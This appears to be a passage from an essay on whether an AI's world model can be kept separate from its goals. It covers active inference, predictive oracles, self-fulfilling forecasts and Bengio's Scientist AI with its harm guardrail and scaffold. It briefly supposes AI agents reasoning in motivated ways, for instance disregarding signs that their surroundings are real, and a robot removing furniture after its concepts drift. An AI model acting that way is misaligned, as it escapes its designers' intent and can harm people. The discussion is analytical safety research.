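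*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, says that the literature contains both kinds of agent. In the version they call optimistic, an agent predicts that it will be well fed, does not revise the prediction, and acts to make it come true. The difficulty they describe is that a prediction that the agent will drink when thirsty has to survive long periods without water, or it would stop motivating the agent to look for some, but the agent also has to give it up on learning that the water is contaminated.

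More recent models keep preferences separate from beliefs. In *How We Think*, a dissertation that includes the paper, Junker (2025) explains that these models store beliefs about the world in two matrices, A and B, and preferred outcomes in another, C. An agent that prefers red but has only seen blue will learn to expect blue and still prefer red. Kulveit's 2018 claim that motivations and beliefs can hardly be disentangled fits the optimistic version much better than it fits these more recent models.

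The separation also depends on how the agent learns. In a method that Sajid and colleagues proposed in 2021, an agent learns its preferences by counting what it observes. Junker compares this to a diner who orders spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that they like it and eats it for the rest of their life. In the simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than their goal came to prefer the obstacles. The agents had separate matrices for beliefs and preferences, but the two converged because the agents learned both from the same data.

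Control as inference, a related approach from reinforcement learning, keeps the goal in a separate variable. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, compare the two approaches. The lead author is the same Beren Millidge who later argued with Kulveit about world models. In control as inference, the agent has an ordinary model of the world plus a variable, O, that records whether a step was optimal, with

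p(O = 1 | s, a) = e^r(s, a)

where rewards are zero or negative so that the result is a valid probability. The agent assumes that O is 1 and infers which actions it must have taken. The goal affects this inference but not the model's account of how the world works. Active inference, in their words, risks "contaminating the veridical generative model" with the agent's preferences.

A separate variable doesn't prevent every kind of wishful thinking. Suppose a safe option has a reward of −1, while a gamble has an equal chance of 0 or −10. The probability of O being 1 is e⁻¹, or 0.37, for the safe option and about 0.50 for the gamble. An agent that assumed success would choose the gamble and infer that it was almost certain to win, even though the gamble's expected reward is −5. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a known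 problem and adds a correction for it to the objective. Millidge and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the agent's predictions about the results of its actions to match its world model. The agent then compares average log probabilities of −1 and −5, and chooses the safe option.

Millidge and colleagues found that one variant of active inference has the same objective as control as inference when the agent can observe the state of the world directly. The standard versions differ in how they explore. Active inference rewards an agent for observations the agent expects to reduce its uncertainty, whereas control as inference encourages only random variation in the agent's actions. Nuijten and colleagues attribute what is distinctive about active inference to extra terms in the objective, not to where the preferences are stored. In three simulated grid worlds, agents with all of these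 terms outperformed agents that lacked some of them.

Differences in exploration can affect the world model even when preferences never bias the agent's perception, because they change which data the agent collects.

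## Can an AI's knowledge be built separately from its goals?

If goals shape a world model mainly by affecting which data it learns from, a designer might build the model first, using data that wasn't selected by the agent's own goals. The designer could then attach a goal, replace it later or leave it out. LeCun's modular agent attaches the goal when it plans. AI safety researchers call a system without a goal, which only answers questions, an oracle.

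### Byrnes's predictive oracle

Byrnes's first contribution to AI safety was a proposal for an oracle that learned only by prediction. Nobody would have to reward it for good answers, so it could not learn to game the reward. It could also come to know more than the people it learned from, since understanding more biology, even biology that people don't know, helps a system predict the missing word in a report of how a treated cell looked under a microscope. The remaining task was to build an interface for getting the knowledge out.

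One reader objected that if asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, a text predictor would produce what people tend to write about cures. Finding a real cure would take a long search, and a search can turn up solutions that technically fit the request but nobody wants. Byrnes replied that any good predictor would search its own concepts and that this isn't dangerous in itself, but agreed that extracting the knowledge was an unsolved problem.

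Byrnes abandoned the plan for another reason. By the time of *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, two years later, Byrnes had come to think that an AI with general human abilities would probably need reinforcement learning. Byrnes still found a purely predictive world model attractive as one part of a larger agent that pursues rewards, but warned that proving this part safe would be only "an infinitesimal step" towards proving the whole agent safe.

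### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even a system that only predicts can affect the world if people act on its predictions. In Byrnes's example, investors secretly watch a model's share-price predictions. When it predicts a rise, they buy, which pushes the price up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing. Suppose prices would otherwise rise half the time, and the buying makes a rise 90% likely. Predictions of a rise then come true 90% of the time and predictions of a fall only 50%, so the model gradually stops predicting falls.

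The model is wrong because its history, h, leaves out the investors' reaction, just as the cat's model of the door was wrong when its data left out the sound of the latch. Byrnes suggests three remedies. People can stop the model's training before they study it, avoid acting on what they see in ways that affect its later data, or include in its data the fact that they are watching. The last remedy lets the model learn that the price rose because people read its forecast and bought.

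Most predictive learning avoids the problem because the answer already exists when the model guesses it, like the next word of an old book. Byrnes calls this postdiction. The learning method also matters, because trial and error strengthens anything that improves the score, including accidental tampering with the answer. Gradient descent follows only the calculations the programmer intended, so it doesn't systematically improve the tampering.

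The danger is greater if developers publish a system's forecasts before selecting for accuracy. For example, a bank might have a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast puts the risk below 50%, but a 99% chance otherwise, because frightened savers would withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be correct, but the average log loss (lower is better) would be 0.20 for the first and 0.06 for the second, because the outcome is more certain in the second case. Developers who selected only for accuracy would therefore keep the system whose forecast makes the bank likely to fail.

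Some forecasts become wrong because people react to them. For example, a road might have an 80% chance of a jam, but only a 20% chance if the forecast is 50% or more, because drivers then avoid it. Every possible forecast for that road is wrong by at least 30 percentage points.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a more elaborate oracle called Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to theories that are simpler and fit the data better. If two theories have equal weight, and one gives an action a 90% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none, the answer is 45%. Ordinary training might settle on the second theory alone and answer 0%.

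The proposal treats dangerous agency as a combination of intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would have intelligence, very few affordances and no goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. By this definition, a classifier that learns by maximising log probability has no goal, but one that gives a certain class double weight does. So the cat whose learning rule gave open doors three times the weight of latched ones would have had a goal inside its world model.

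Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the current design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It begins by rewriting the training text so that most statements become records of who said what. For example, "The cellar is dry" becomes "the seller wrote that the cellar is dry". Whether the cellar is dry becomes a hidden variable that the system, called the Predictor, has to estimate. A user can then ask about the cellar itself, which is meant to avoid the problem with the Alzheimer's question.

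This also lets the Predictor use writers' goals to explain what they wrote, and discount their statements accordingly, instead of imitating those goals. Suppose the cellar is equally likely to be dry or damp. The seller would call a dry cellar dry 95% of the time and a damp cellar dry 80% of the time, so the seller's statement that it is dry raises the probability only from 50% to 54%. The same statement from a neighbour who would call a damp cellar dry only 10% of the time raises it to 90%.

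The Predictor's training must also be "consequence-invariant". It uses a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after the Predictor gives an answer may reward it, penalise it or influence which version the developers keep. The developers can add later observations to the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary evidence.

These requirements secure rule independence and keep the current Predictor from influencing its own data, but they don't make the data independent of people's goals. Although the Predictor can discount a seller's claim about the cellar, it can't recover a measurement that nobody thought was worth taking. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether a finite dataset will contain enough information to reveal the relevant hazards. Later datasets would also record the results of what earlier users chose to ask and do, so their goals could shape the data used for later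 generations of the system.

### Where the goals go

Scientist AI moves any necessary goals into a scaffold, which is ordinary code with rules that people can inspect. In the bank example, the Predictor would estimate the chance of failure under each forecast the scaffold might publish. The scaffold could then choose the 5% forecast over the equally consistent 99% one because it is safer. In the road example, where no forecast is consistent, it could choose the one that comes closest.

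Before releasing an answer, a guardrail compares the log-odds of harm, log[p/(1 − p)], if the system answers with the log-odds if it stays silent. If the bank's risk of failure is 5% when the system stays silent, publishing the 99% forecast raises the log-odds of failure from −2.9 to 4.6, so the guardrail would withhold the forecast. The same check can apply to actions that other systems propose. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences, but causing those consequences does not improve the Predictor's training score.

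Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this by

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Among randomly initialised Predictors with about the same training loss, at most a share R are dangerous, and training can multiply that share by at most C. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. For example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 turns for each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

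The theorem doesn't require the mistakes to be independent, but it is less useful the more they share a common cause. If one bias lowered every estimate of harm, and 1% of Predictors had that bias, R could be about 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such systematic errors would be dangerous, but argue that they should be rare and that training doesn't directly favour them. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could refute a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the estimate correct.

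The design is still largely a list of requirements. It has no finished method for rewriting the training text, and its guarantees of accuracy hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power. LawZero (2026), the non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing its core components. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million (Fortin, 2026, *ALL IN 2026*). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*).

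### The case for learners that choose

In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete passive systems, because a system that chooses its own data and computations learns and reasons better than one that doesn't.

A learner that uses earlier results to choose its next test can need far fewer tests. For example, if a heating system has 1,024 settings and comes on at every setting above some unknown point, a learner that always tests the middle of the remaining range finds the point in ten tests. A learner that sees the results of randomly chosen settings needs about 1,500 on average. Nobody can write out the ten best tests beforehand, because each depends on the previous result. Choosing what to compute next can help in the same way, since a mathematician who notices that a line of argument is failing can spend the time on another.

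A learner that chooses its data well must prefer informative results, but it need not have any preference about the world. The best test is the one that halves the remaining possibilities, whether the learner prefers heat or cold. Bengio and colleagues argue along similar lines. Their scaffold can search databases and run code, and any learned component that chooses among these tools should be judged by whether predictions improve. They add that their safety argument would not cover a Predictor that was itself trained on the effects of its actions.

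Their reply works best for a narrow question such as the one about the heating. No learner can investigate everything in a large world, and reducing uncertainty about beetles is as informative as reducing it about cancer, so somebody has to choose which questions matter. In Scientist AI, the people who use the system and write its scaffold make that choice, and their priorities will determine which parts of the world it comes to know well. Its knowledge would therefore reflect their goals, even though it would have none of its own.

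### Byrnes's dilemma

In 2023 Byrnes restated the argument for agency as a dilemma. If an AI can use its full intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking and choose what to learn from, its desires will influence its beliefs, and it will be at least somewhat open to motivated reasoning. Byrnes doubted that an AI without this ability would ever do innovative science at a human level, and gave GPT-4 as an example of such an AI.

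In people, looking for flaws in a plan is unpleasant because the same system evaluates both plans and imagined failures. A reader suggested that a programmer might avoid this in an AI by giving it separate modes for planning and for finding faults, with different evaluations in each. Byrnes guessed, with low confidence, that this wouldn't work, because useful thinking often mixes the two and an agent needs a common scale to weigh time spent on one against time on the other. Byrnes expected capable AIs to learn habits that correct most of the resulting bias, as careful people do.

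AI has since done innovative work. It has proved major open conjectures in mathematics, and Zitnik's *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) reports that several AI research systems have produced findings that laboratories then confirmed. Jaffe and Sherburn's "TasteVal" (October 2026) found that Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts.

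Whether this refutes Byrnes depends on how these systems learn. A language model's parameters, θ, normally stay fixed while it works. The model chooses what to try, reads the result and chooses again. Each result is added to the history, h, which changes the model's later predictions. In this sense the model directs its own learning, but it loses what it has learned once its notes are gone.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, which makes some of the effects of those attempts permanent, though developers still choose the problems and the rewards. A model's discovery can also reach later models if developers train them on it or if it improves the developers' methods, but it is unclear how much of what working systems find enters the training of their successors.

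The cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is easiest to complete where checking results takes little effort. Zitnik contrasts mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution as soon as it appears, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. In biomedicine, the full cycle is "still often anecdotal".

The 2026 systems therefore belong mostly with the AIs that direct their own thinking. They aren't clear counterexamples to Byrnes's view, and both Byrnes and Branwen would have expected them to use reinforcement learning. But they show that an AI can make important discoveries by directing its own thinking within a task, without continuing to update its parameters from what it discovers.

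If Byrnes is right, these systems should also be prone to motivated reasoning, but this would be hard to recognise. Suppose a developer tells an agent that it is working in a simulation, and the agent disregards signs that its surroundings are real. This could be motivated reasoning, since believing in the simulation would let the agent continue with its task, but misplaced trust in its instructions would produce the same behaviour.

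Failures in research are similarly ambiguous. When researchers gave AI agents six days to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers, the agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the questions. They repeatedly failed to retreat effectively from dead ends, perhaps because they were attached to their first approach, or perhaps because they didn't have a better one.

We can learn little from mathematics about this half of the dilemma. A proof checker rejects a faulty step whatever the system's goals, so even a biased mathematician can produce a correct proof. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which one component pursues the goal and another, the Predictor, judges its work with no stake in the result. But a proof checker can rely on exact rules, whereas the Predictor would have to judge claims about medicine or politics without them, and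 nobody has yet shown that it can.

### Replacing a goal

Designers who build agents instead of oracles will sometimes want to give an existing agent a new goal. A world model that depends only partly on the old goal may be unreliable for the new one, even though most of what it contains is true. Its mistakes cluster in situations the agent never encountered while pursuing the old goal, and the new goal may require the agent to act in those situations.

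A few gaps in a model can spoil a long plan. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of being right about each familiar step and a 70% chance for each unfamiliar one. If the chances are independent, the model is right about every step of a familiar ten-step plan 90% of the time. If five of the steps are unfamiliar, this falls to 16%, even though the model may be almost entirely accurate overall.

Pursuing the old goal also corrected only certain mistakes. If the hungry cat wrongly believed a place had food, it soon found out by going there. It had no reason to test its beliefs about warmth, so when its goal changes to keeping warm, it may be wrong about which places are warm. It will discover that a supposedly warm place is cold by going there, but it may never discover that a supposedly cold place is warm. An agent more dangerous than a cat could do harm by acting on its mistaken beliefs before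 it corrects them.

Letting the agent explore before it switches from the old goal to the new one would help, particularly if the designer knows roughly what the new goal will require. Keeping records of the old raw observations would also help, because the designer could train a new model on them. Neither helps if the records leave out something the new goal is about.

A more basic problem arises if the model never learned a concept that the new goal requires. The cat's model of the corridor, for example, tracked its position but not the colour of the walls. Any reward r(z) that the planner calculates from the model's state z must therefore be the same for green walls as for red ones. If the walls are green one time in eight, the planner's best estimate of the reward is 1/8 everywhere. An engineer could add a sensor that detects green and gives the reward correctly, but the cat still couldn't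 plan to get it until its model had learned what changes the colour.

### Goals in the model's own concepts

Millidge proposes using reinforcement learning to make a model pursue concepts it has already learned, so that developers don't have to define them from scratch. A model that learns to predict human writing should form concepts of human values, because people constantly discuss them and judge one another by them. Millidge expects this approach to become easier as models grow, since small models may lack these concepts, but considers it unproven that reinforcement learning reliably makes a model pursue the intended ones.

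The experiment with ships' crews gives some support to both the hope and the doubt. The model's knowledge of the Charter was at least partly separate from its motive, but the motive was easy to change.

A goal stated in a model's concepts also changes when the concepts do. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding:

r(z) = w · z

If w points in the same direction as the concept "tidy", and all the vectors have length 1, the reward for any other concept is the cosine of the angle between it and "tidy". An empty room might start with a cosine of 0.2. If the robot reads many articles that praise tidy, empty rooms, its predictive learning could move the two concepts closer and raise the cosine to 0.6. The reward for an empty room would triple, and the robot might start removing the furniture, even though w had not changed. Millidge thinks propaganda works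 on people in a similar way, by repeatedly associating a new idea with something they already like.

Concepts may also carry values before anyone attaches a reward. Byrnes points out that people who dislike an activity are unlikely to count it as an example of "flourishing". A model that learns "flourishing" from their writing will learn their dislikes as part of the word's meaning. If a designer then gives an agent with this world model the goal of helping people flourish, part of that goal will have come from the model.

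Millidge noticed a possible case in 2023, when ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. He doubted that human raters had ever judged such songs, and suggested that the model had applied the raters' general approval and disapproval to them, using associations it already had. This remains a guess because outsiders couldn't see the ratings.

Value-laden concepts are mostly an advantage for Millidge, whose aim is to give AI human values. They are a problem for a designer who wants to replace one set of values with another, since the old value judgments may remain in the concepts. Stating the goal as something measurable would avoid these concepts, but it would leave out most of what people care about. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of an AI that reduces the prevalence of deadly diseases to zero by eliminating all life.

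Scientist AI's guardrail also relies on the model's concepts, because people specify in ordinary language what counts as harm. The guardrail uses these concepts only to block answers and actions, and it is meant to account for several interpretations at once. Suppose the Predictor assigns an 80% probability to "harm" meaning only physical injury, and 20% to it also including distress. An action that can't injure anyone but has a 50% chance of causing distress then has a 10% chance of being harmful, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block it. Bengio and colleagues leave people to decide what counts as harm, and say this is a very difficult question that their work doesn't resolve.
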